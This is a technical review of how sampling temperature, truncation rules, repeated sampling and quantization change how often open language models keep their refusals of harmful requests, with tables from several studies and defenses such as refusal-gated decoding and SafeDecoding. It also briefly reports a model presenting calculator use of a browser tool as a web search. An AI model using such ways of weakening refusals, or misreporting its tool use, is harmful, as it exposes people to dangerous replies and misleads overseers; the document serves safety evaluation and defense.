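Howard and colleagues measured how often refusals under greedy decoding survive sampling. They gave seven open models 2,650 prompts from three safety test sets, about half of which the models should refuse. For each prompt they recorded the greedy reply and ten sampled replies at each of three temperatures, and three judge models voted on whether each reply was a refusal. At a temperature of 2, sampling preserved an average of 91.9% of the greedy refusals, with a range of 84.0% to 97.9% across models and test sets. At a temperature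 of 1, the range was 94.0% to 99.7%.

The losses look larger when each prompt is sampled repeatedly. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused under greedy decoding that received at least one coherent, non-refusing reply in ten samples. The second column gives the truncation rule, which stayed the same at every temperature.

| Model | Truncation | $T=1$ | $T=1.5$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
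| Qwen2.5 7B | top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 17.2 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | 14.2 | 18.6 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 10.5 | 15.8 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 16.9 | 25.8 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | p-less | 3.2 | 5.9 | 15.6 |

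The failures are concentrated on a minority of prompts. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 refused under greedy decoding, 6.2% of its samples at a temperature of 2 were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt had carried the same risk, about 47% would have failed at least once in ten samples. Only 25% of the refused prompts did, so most refusals must be very stable and some quite fragile.

The reply that replaces a refusal can be harmless. Some of the refused prompts were themselves harmless, including about 14% of those that Gemma 4 E4B refused. The 91.9% figure also includes gibberish, and Qwen3.8 produced a fair amount of it at the highest temperature. On prompts that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7% to 1.4% of samples at temperature 2 were harmful.

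### The same refusal in other words

With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 refused 91 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". The usual refusal is therefore well within the high-probability part of the model's output distribution, but this does not mean that refusal depends on those exact words.

At a temperature of 2, 57% of Qwen2.5's samples on these 91 prompts began with the same four tokens as the greedy reply. Another 19% opened with a different refusal phrase from Howard and colleagues' list, and 24% opened with none of the listed phrases. Most of that 24% probably still refused, because Qwen2.5 preserved 93% of its refusals on the same benchmark in the main experiment.

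In the larger sample from all three test sets, the share of Qwen2.5's replies that opened with a standard refusal phrase also fell, from 72.5% at a temperature of 1 to 47.3% at 2. The share that refused in any form fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%. Much of the difference came from replies such as "I would advise against such prejudiced or harmful stereotypes", which refuse without a standard phrase. Searching only for standard phrases would therefore greatly overstate the drop in refusals.

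Refusals survive rewording partly because whether the model will refuse is largely determined before it writes anything. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. The classifier scored a refused prompt higher than an answered one more than 99% of the time. The word "sorry" became Qwen2.5's top prediction only in the last quarter of its layers. If the state already favors refusing, several tokens in the head can begin a refusal, and sampling one instead of another changes only the wording.

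### Why top-p protects less at high temperature

Suppose a refusing token has probability $r$ at a temperature of 1 and a single complying token has the rest. Raising the temperature to $T$ replaces the odds, $r/(1-r)$, with their $T$-th root. Top-p sampling, applied afterwards, removes the complying token only if

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\ \ge\ \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{T}$$

The table gives the smallest $r$ that satisfies this condition.

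| Top-p setting | $T=1$ | $T=1.5$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.941 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.964 | 0.988 |
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 0.997 |

At a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.95, a complying token that originally had a probability of only 0.4% is not cut off and has about a 6% chance of being drawn.

The results from the seven models fit this reasoning but do not test it, because each model kept one truncation rule throughout. Comparing the models does not test it either, because their failure rates also depend on things other than the sampling settings. Gemma 4 E4B and Gemma 4 12B used identical settings, but the smaller model lost at least one refusal on 38.2% of prompts and the larger on 14.5%. Qwen2.5 had one of the strictest cutoffs and the highest failure rate at a temperature of 1.

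Howard and colleagues switched Llama 3.1 to p-less sampling, which adapts its cutoff to how spread out the distribution is, because the model's default, top-p at 0.9 without a top-k limit, failed at high temperatures. In a pilot run with the default, 70.5% of replies were incoherent at a temperature of 1.5 and 99.97% at 2. At these temperatures the tail holds so much probability that top-p has to keep many unlikely tokens to reach 0.9. The other six models had a top-k limit of 20 or 64, which caps the number of tokens kept at any temperature. When truncation is too loose, refusals can become incoherent along with the rest of a model's output.

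### Changing one setting at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in an appendix to *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, varying temperature, top-p and top-k separately. They used two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that they had trained to decide whether to refuse before starting their chain of thought. They tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of plainly harmful requests, and WildJailbreak, whose requests are harder to recognize as harmful.

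Failures to refuse generally became more common as higher temperatures flattened the distribution or higher top-p and top-k values allowed more tokens. Temperature had the largest effect, with a marked rise in failures on WildJailbreak above 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects, mainly visible at very high values. Truncation therefore removed more compliant responses than refusals for these models.

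The weak effect of top-p is expected at a low temperature, and Chen and colleagues normally sampled at 0.6. A complying opening with a 3% probability at temperature 1 falls to about 0.3% at 0.6, which leaves top-p very little to remove. If they kept the temperature at 0.6 while varying top-p, they tested it where it could have little effect. Their training also encourages an immediate refusal, which probably concentrates probability on a few opening tokens. Before that training, the same two models failed to refuse about 60% of the WildJailbreak requests, and truncation might have affected them differently.

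Older benchmark work differs on how much sampling matters. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared 56 models on 440 unsafe instructions, mostly at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p switched off. They took one reply per instruction and warned in a footnote that other settings could noticeably change a model's safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) wrote that earlier work had found the choice between greedy and random decoding to matter less than the prompt format, but they called for more research.

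For their own tests, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on harmless instructions, then ran SORRY-Bench with greedy decoding and at a temperature of 0.7. The Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests on average at the higher temperature, although the ranges across training runs overlapped considerably. The Mistral models showed no discernible difference. For one Llama configuration, the share of fulfilled requests varied between 73% and 82% depending only on the random seed used in training, so a comparison based on a single training run could easily have shown the effect of temperature in the wrong direction.

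Two features of these tests make a small effect unsurprising. Fraser and colleagues combined the higher temperature with min-p sampling at 0.1, which discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. If the program applies temperature first, a token survives at temperature 0.7 only if it was originally at least a fifth as likely as the top token. This strict cutoff leaves little room for unusual replies. Opposite changes on individual prompts can also cancel out in the average over 440 requests.

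### How often a reply changes between samples

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested individual prompts with both top-p and top-k switched off. Four models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose five replies at a given temperature did not all receive the same label.

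| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

The first row should be all zeros because greedy decoding involves no random choice, but small rounding differences on the graphics processor can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens ranks first. Llama gave five identical greedy replies to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen2.5 to only 17.6%. The judge also gave different labels to identical text for 9 of the 154 prompts on which all five of Qwen2.5's replies matched exactly.

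Many of the changes were between refusal and partial compliance. Across all 20 replies, 24.9% of prompts changed label on average. This fell to 11.4% when partial compliance was counted as refusal and to 17.8% when it was counted as compliance. Some instability remains either way, but the measured rate depends heavily on how researchers classify hedged answers.

Instability was also concentrated in certain subjects. A closer analysis of Llama, which used a different judge, counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. By that measure, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. Larsen suggests that models respond inconsistently where the boundary of harm is unclear, and copyright is an obvious example.

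Larsen also estimates how many attempts someone would need to get a compliant reply. Among the 454 combinations of model and prompt that produced at least one, the median was two attempts, which means that in about half of these cases the model complied at least half of the time. Most were not cases where a model that reliably refused happened to comply by chance. In the other 87% of combinations, none of the 20 replies fully complied.

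Comparing these figures with the earlier ones doesn't isolate the effect of truncation, because the prompts, the judges and the definition of a change all differed. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3.1 8B's label changed on 23.6% of prompts without truncation, while p-less sampling produced a non-refusal on 3.2% of the prompts the model refused under greedy decoding. Truncation might explain all, some or none of the gap. A fair test would sample the same model on the same prompts with the cutoff on and off.

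One sample per prompt is often enough to measure safety at low temperature but is less reliable at high temperature. A single greedy reply from Llama agreed with the majority of five replies on 98.7% of prompts. At a temperature of 1, agreement fell to 90.3%, and taking three replies raised it to 94.8%.

### Checking for a refusal before sampling

A refusal usually shows within the first few tokens of the greedy reply, so an operator can check for one before sampling. Howard and colleagues use a version of this check that they call refusal-gated decoding. The program generates a greedy reply and, after each token, compares the text with a list of refusal openings. If the text so far is "I", it could still become "I cannot", so the check continues. If it is "I think", it matches nothing on the list, so the program discards the greedy text and samples a new reply from the original prompt at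 high temperature. If the text keeps matching, the program finishes the greedy refusal and returns it.

These checks raised the share of greedy refusals preserved at a temperature of 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. They added only 2% to 4% to the typical response time for prompts that the model answered, because most ended after two or three tokens. At least 98.1% of those prompts still went to ordinary high-temperature sampling, with their output distribution unchanged.

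The method relies on its list to recognize refusals, and it missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals and 2.5% of Llama's. It sent those prompts to ordinary sampling. About a quarter of the missed refusals opened with an explicit refusal in unlisted wording. Others began by challenging the request or changing the subject. Hardly any started as though complying and refused later. Most samples on the missed prompts still refused, but repeated sampling makes a non-refusal more likely. With ten attempts, 11.9% of the prompts that Qwen2.5 refused greedily produced at least one non-refusal, compared with 25.1% without the check.

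The check also preserves mistaken refusals. On harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, Gemma 4 E4B gave a coherent answer in 76.6% of ordinary samples at a temperature of 2, but in 68.5% with the check, because ordinary sampling sometimes produced an answer where the model would otherwise have refused unnecessarily. The check also doesn't stop the model from answering a harmful prompt that it already answers under greedy decoding. Earlier studies found that changing the sampling settings alone can weaken an open model's refusals, and anyone who runs such a model can leave the check out.

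### When compliance is the likelier reply

Truncation is more likely to remove refusals on prompts where the model usually complies. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) examined specially written prompts that had defeated models' safety training. In their example from Vicuna-7B, "Sure" had by far the highest probability for the first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" still ranked near the top. When the model sampled one of these, it went on to refuse.

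Top-k keeps a high-ranking token, but top-p can still remove it. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.92, "Sorry" 0.05 and a second complying token 0.03. The table shows how often the model would open with "Sorry" under settings from the studies above.

| Setting | Chance of opening with "Sorry" |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% |
| $T=0.6$, top-p 0.95 (Chen and colleagues) | 0% |
| $T=0.7$, no truncation (SORRY-Bench) | 1.5% |
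| $T=1$, no truncation (Larsen) | 5.0% |
| $T=1$, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 (Qwen2.5) | 0% |
| $T=1$, top-p 0.95, top-k 64 (Gemma 4) | 5.2% |
| $T=2$, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 (Qwen2.5) | 18.9% |
| $T=2$, top-p 0.95, top-k 64 (Gemma 4) | 16.5% |

Several common sampling settings eliminate the refusal even though "Sorry" is the second most likely token. A high temperature brings it back by shifting probability from likely tokens to less likely ones, which also weakens refusals on prompts where the model usually refuses.

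The measurements on the seven models give some evidence of this recovery. Gemma 4 E2B refused 83.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest under greedy decoding and 86.2% under refusal-gated decoding at a temperature of 2. Even if refusal-gated decoding kept every greedy refusal, the extra 2.7 points must have come from sampled replies to the 16.5% of prompts that the model had not refused under greedy decoding. At least 16% of those replies were therefore refusals. The same calculation gives at least 7% for Llama on WildJailbreak.

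With ordinary sampling at a temperature of 2, Llama lost about 8% of the refusals it gave under greedy decoding on WildJailbreak. Its overall refusal rate on the harmful prompts fell only from 73.7% to 71.9%, because it also refused some requests that it would have answered under greedy decoding.

Xu and colleagues turned the surviving refusal tokens into a defense. They trained a second copy of the model, the expert, on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. At each of the first few positions, their method takes the tokens that rank highly in both copies and gives each a new score:

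$$\text{score}(v)=p_v+\alpha\,(p'_v-p_v)$$

Here $p_v$ is the original model's probability for the token, $p'_v$ is the expert's, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha=3$, a refusing token with a probability of 0.05 in the original and 0.80 in the expert gets a score of 2.30. A complying token that falls from 0.92 to 0.10 gets −1.54, so the model refuses. The method works only if a refusing token ranks high enough in the original model to be among the shared candidates. Across five models and six kinds of attack, it reduced harmful replies more than the six other defenses tested.

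Raising the probability of a refusal that was not already likely can worsen a model's responses to harmless requests. Howard and colleagues compared SafeDecoding with their own method on Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 2.

| Test set | Harmful requests refused, SafeDecoding | Harmful requests refused, refusal-gated | Harmless requests answered, SafeDecoding | Harmless requests answered, refusal-gated |
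|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 99.7% | 92.3% | 33.9% | 86.4% |
| XSTest | 98.1% | 96.3% | 56.2% | 86.5% |
| WildJailbreak | 93.4% | 75.7% | 70.9% | 91.9% |

They also tried a softer version of their check. When the greedy token did not fit any known refusal, the program looked at the other leading tokens. If the ones that could still begin a refusal had a combined probability of at least 5%, it took the most likely of them and continued checking. This raised the share of prompts handled correctly on WildJailbreak from 83.8% to 85.3%, but lowered it on JailbreakBench from 89.4% to 84.0%. Since the change can only add refusals, the drop must have come from wrongly refusing harmless requests. A refusal token among the leading tokens often indicates a doubtful-looking request, but many such requests are harmless.

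## Rare continuations: what sampling rules exclude and what tests miss

Truncation removes errors that training leaves in a model. The training loss grows without limit as the model's probability for the actual next token approaches zero, so the model learns to give every token a little probability, even tokens that make no sense in context.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the result as a mixture:

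$$P(v)=\lambda P^*(v)+(1-\lambda)\,Q(v)$$

Here $P^*$ is the true distribution of text, $Q$ is nearly uniform noise, and $\lambda$ is close to 1. On this view, truncation should keep the tokens that $P^*$ allows and discard those that come only from $Q$.

The mixture also limits how likely a noise token can be. With $\lambda=0.8$ and a vocabulary of 50,000, the noise makes up 20% of the total probability, but it gives each token a probability of only about 0.000004. A token with a much higher probability than that must belong to $P^*$.

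Top-p sampling often discards such tokens. After the words "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 keeps only "is" and removes good continuations such as "was". In general, top-p at 0.95 can remove a token with a probability of almost 0.05, more than 10,000 times the noise level in this example.

Hewitt and colleagues propose keeping every token above a probability floor instead. Their epsilon-sampling uses a fixed floor, such as 0.0003. This works badly after a word like "The", where thousands of continuations are reasonable and most fall below the floor. Eta-sampling therefore lowers the floor when the entropy $h$ is high:

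$$\eta=\min\left(\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,e^{-h}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.0009$, eta-sampling's probability floor stays at 0.0009 until the entropy reaches about 3.5 nats, then falls, reaching about 0.00007 at 6 nats. People judged long documents generated with eta-sampling more plausible than those generated with earlier methods.

If a token that would open a harmful reply has a probability of 3%, both floors would keep it. The theory gives no reason to remove it, because 3% is far above the noise level. Top-p thus protects against rare harmful replies as a side effect of what Hewitt and colleagues consider a flaw.

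### What a threshold can guarantee

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that a high enough threshold removes every invalid token, meaning every token with $P^*(v)=0$. Suppose the model never gives a token less than $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability. All the tokens other than $v$ then have a combined probability of at least $e^{-\delta}(1-P^*(v))$, which leaves $v$ with at most

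$$P(v)\le 1-e^{-\delta}\bigl(1-P^*(v)\bigr)\le P^*(v)+1-e^{-\delta}$$

An invalid token therefore has a probability of at most $1-e^{-\delta}$, so a sampler that keeps only tokens above this value will never choose an invalid one.

If the model underestimates some tokens by 10%, the guarantee requires a threshold of 0.1, which also excludes every valid token the model gives a probability of 0.1 or less. A threshold of 0.0009 provides the guarantee only if the model underestimates no token by more than 0.09%. Real models almost certainly make larger errors, so the proof helps explain why thresholds work but does not establish the guarantee for the ones in use.

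A probability threshold cannot separate good tokens from bad ones if a bad token ranks higher than a good one. Finlayson and colleagues show an example in GPT-2 XL's predictions after the word "Taylor". One cause is that the model computes tens of thousands of scores from a much shorter hidden state, so it cannot represent every possible distribution. They use this limitation to identify valid tokens without relying on rank alone. For each token, their method checks whether any true distribution that excludes the token could have led a well-trained model to the same output. If none could, the token is valid, even if its probability is low. In pilot tests, this method did better than thresholds when sampling was close to greedy.

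"Valid" here means only that a token can occur in the kind of text the model learned from. The openings of a harmful answer and of a refusal are both valid in this sense. The theory concerns coherence, and a sampler could satisfy it perfectly and still produce dangerous text.

### How often truncation removes a writer's word

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how often truncation would prevent a model from choosing the word a human writer chose. They ran 5,261 human texts (fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports) through five open models with up to 11 billion parameters, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B. At each position, they checked whether the writer's next token was in the head. The exclusion rate is the share of positions where it was not:

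$$R=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\,[x_t\notin \text{head}_t]$$

where $x_t$ is the writer's token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Rule | Average tokens kept | Probability cut off | Exclusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, $k=10$ | 10 | 18% | 18.8% |
| Top-k, $k=50$ | 50 | 8% | 8.1% |
| Top-p, $p=0.9$ | 86 | 8% | 8.8% |
| Top-p, $p=0.95$ | 211 | 4% | 4.7% |
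| Epsilon-sampling, floor 0.0003 | 91 | 4% | 4.2% |
| Eta-sampling, $\varepsilon=0.0009$ | 89 | 5% | 5.3% |

In every row, the exclusion rate nearly equals the probability cut off. A well-calibrated model would show the same pattern, since writers would choose tail tokens about as often as the model predicts. Much of the blind spot therefore comes directly from cutting off probability, and a better model would not necessarily remove it. The choice of rule still matters. Epsilon-sampling excluded half as many of the writers' tokens as top-p at 0.9 while keeping about as many tokens on average, because it keeps more where many continuations are plausible.

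Truncation mostly affected content words, such as nouns and verbs. In a separate test on three smaller GPT-2 models, top-k sampling with k = 50 excluded 24.4% of the tokens in content words and 2.7% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of".

Garcés Arias and colleagues conclude that truncation helps explain why people can detect machine-written text. Simple classifiers that used only a text's predictability and variety of wording ranked a machine text as more machine-like than a human one in about 97% of pairs. Switching to probability floors made text from Qwen2-7B harder to detect but had mixed effects on text from GPT-2 XL.

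Garcés Arias and colleagues did not count hedges, warnings or refusals separately, so none of this shows that the excluded words matter for safety. Hedging verbs such as "may" normally count as function words, so top-k at 50 probably keeps most of them. The names of drugs and side effects in medical warnings are content words, so they are more likely to be cut off. Testing this would require human-written warnings with the important words marked.

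### Forecasting replies too rare to observe

An output that never appears in a thousand test queries may still appear when a deployed model answers a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply shows a particular behavior. A query can have an elicitation probability of 0.001 even if every reply in the test was a refusal.

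The forecasts cover three quantities for a deployment of $n$ queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability of any query. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one reply shows the behavior when each query gets one reply.

The method converts each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line at the top end. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If $p_n$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, a straight line with slope $a$ implies

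$$-\log p_n = C\,n^{-1/|a|}$$

so $-\log p_n$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, two-thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two-thirds again gives the forecast below.

| Queries | Exponent | Forecast for the riskiest query |
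|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

If each of a million queries gets one reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is roughly 70%, even though the riskiest query has only about a 6.5% chance of producing one. Most of the total risk comes from hundreds of slightly less risky queries. Jones and colleagues also found that aggregate risk could be high when no single query was very risky.

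Truncation would interrupt this smooth growth. Suppose a single opening token decides whether the model complies, and the operator uses top-p at 0.95. Every query with an elicitation probability below 5% then has zero risk. On the same forecast, the first query above 5% appears after about 600,000 queries, and the risk jumps from zero to 5%. A tester who sampled 1,000 queries with top-p would see only zeros and have no trend to extrapolate. It would be better to forecast from untruncated probabilities and then apply the cutoff.

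### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by far more. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

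Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling. They therefore missed the many other ways to word the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the risks were higher to begin with, which leaves less room for error on this scale.

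The forecast can fail badly if the test lacks the most dangerous kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. It underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, by 1.8 orders of magnitude in one example with Qwen3-0.6B. If one kind of prompt makes up 0.3% of traffic, a test of 44 prompts will miss it 88% of the time, and a line fitted to the other prompts' scores can't show that it exists. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned models to make their worst cases easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments.

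### Rare inputs and rare samples

Earlier work looked for rare inputs instead of rare samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a random input would make a small model choose a particular next token. They used greedy decoding, so each input always led to the same output. The models had one to four layers, and the target tokens appeared for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. To learn the true rates, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each combination of model and input type, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 model calls.

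Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output, then gives them less weight to keep the average correct, as with randomly drawn teacher tokens in distillation.

Importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations. One version split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This version did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

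More recent work has extended both approaches to chat models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often randomly generated prompts cause extremely long or repetitive replies, again with greedy decoding. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) applies importance sampling to the replies, sampling from a less safe version of the model and weighting each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original.

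Angell and colleagues also gave five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that led to at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 replies at $T=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The greedy test could not distinguish Llama 3.1 8B from Qwen2.5 7B, but repeated sampling separated them by ten points. The judge model may have wrongly flagged some replies as harmful. A judge that made this mistake once in 10,000 replies would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests. If the judge's error rate was similar for all the models, Olmo's low result suggests that it was at most about one in 50,000, which is too low for judging errors alone to explain the high figures for Llama and Qwen.

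Angell and colleagues also had another model paraphrase the requests without trying to defeat the safety training. This often changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

### A test covers only the sampler it used

If none of 10,000 sampled replies to a prompt is harmful, a tester can normally be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.03%, but only for the sampler used in the test. Sampling with top-p at 0.95 will never produce a complying opening that has a 4.9% chance, but without truncation about 490 of the 10,000 replies would begin with it. Raising the temperature can also make it appear.

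Sampling settings can change how safe a model appears in tests. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B looked less safe under top-k than under top-p, because top-k keeps several tokens even when one has nearly all the probability. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested a version of OLMo 3 7B at different temperatures, with top-p at 0.9. On one set of prompts, the share of unsafe answers stayed between 3.0% and 3.9% up to a temperature of 1, rose to 8.3% at 1.3, and was 5.7% at 1.6. At 1.6, the model also fulfilled none of the requests in SORRY-Bench, but only because its output had become incoherent.

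Many safety tests use a single sampling setting. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), for example, set the temperature to 0 wherever possible and used the provider's default where the interface did not expose it. A temperature of 0 makes results easier to reproduce, but if the model's greedy reply is a refusal, the test will miss a harmful reply that has a 40% chance under ordinary sampling.

Testing without truncation gives more information, because a tester can reuse the samples to estimate the results of a truncated sampler at the same temperature. Each reply $y$ gets the weight

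$$w(y)=\prod_t\frac{1}{1-m_t}\ \text{ if every token is in the head, and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $m_t$ is the tail mass at position $t$. Nothing similar works in the other direction, because truncated samples contain no examples of the replies that truncation removed. The method is practical only for short texts or small tails. If the tail holds 5% at each position, 36% of 20-token openings contain no tail token, but only about one in five million 300-token replies does.

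Even large tests on realistic conversations can miss rare behavior. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past ChatGPT conversations with a new model before its release. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million.

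The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), compares these forecasts with what happened after release. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 messages. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test and production environments, which can include the sampling pipeline and the behavior of tools. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the environments had matched perfectly. They did not measure how much of the mismatch came from sampling settings, but a developer can remove that part by testing with the settings users will get.

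## Refusals after quantization

The weights users run can also differ from those the developer tested. Many people run quantized copies of open models on phones and laptops, and a 4-bit copy takes about a quarter of the space of the 16-bit original. Quantization shifts scores without cutting off the tail, so researchers can use quantized models to test whether the refusals a model only narrowly prefers are lost first under compression.

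The simplest quantization method splits the weights into small groups and rounds each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. Four bits allow 16 values. If the weights in a group run from −0.08 to 0.07, the values are 0.01 apart and rounding changes each weight by at most 0.005. Eight bits allow 256 values, which reduces the maximum change to about 0.0003.

### Audits that disagree

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested four quantization methods on two models. They asked each version 1,067 sensitive questions and used Gemma 2 27B to judge the answers. Its judgments agreed with those of human experts 92% of the time. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

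| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. The number of bits was also a poor predictor of safety, since the 2-bit AQLM copy of Llama gave more safe answers than the 4-bit QuIP# copy. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites a larger version of this audit, with 66 quantized variants, which also found no method consistently safest.

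*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses, but quantization explains only part of them. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of harmful instructions before quantization and 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ. However, the AWQ test used a higher temperature, at which the original model already complied with 29.8%, so quantization added 12.6 points.

The other three methods in that study can fine-tune the model as they quantize it. One of them, QLoRA, produced a compliance rate of 42.3% at 4 bits and 41.7% at 8 bits when trained on only ten harmless conversations. Rounding errors are roughly sixteen times smaller at 8 bits, so the near-equal rates suggest that fine-tuning caused most of the increase in compliance. When the ten conversations contained harmful replies, the 4-bit rate reached 85.3%.

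*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models, none much larger than 7 billion parameters. In Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format of the program llama.cpp, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 percentage points according to a judge model. The largest change was 8.2 points in a 3-bit format and 16.4 in a 2-bit one. With AWQ and GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round, the largest changes were 56.8 and 51.4 points.

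Ordinary quality checks would have missed many of these losses. In seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies, the directly measured refusal rate fell by at least 12 points, while answer quality improved or stayed within two points of the original's. The size of the losses is less certain than their existence, because Kadadekar's two measures of refusal, text-pattern matching and a judge model, differed by 65 points for one copy of Mistral 7B.

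The copies that lost the most refusals also tended to begin their replies in more varied ways, perhaps because rounding moved probability from the usual refusing opening to other tokens. However, Kadadekar measured the entropy of the first-token distribution in 17 copies, and changes in entropy did not distinguish the dangerous copies from the others.

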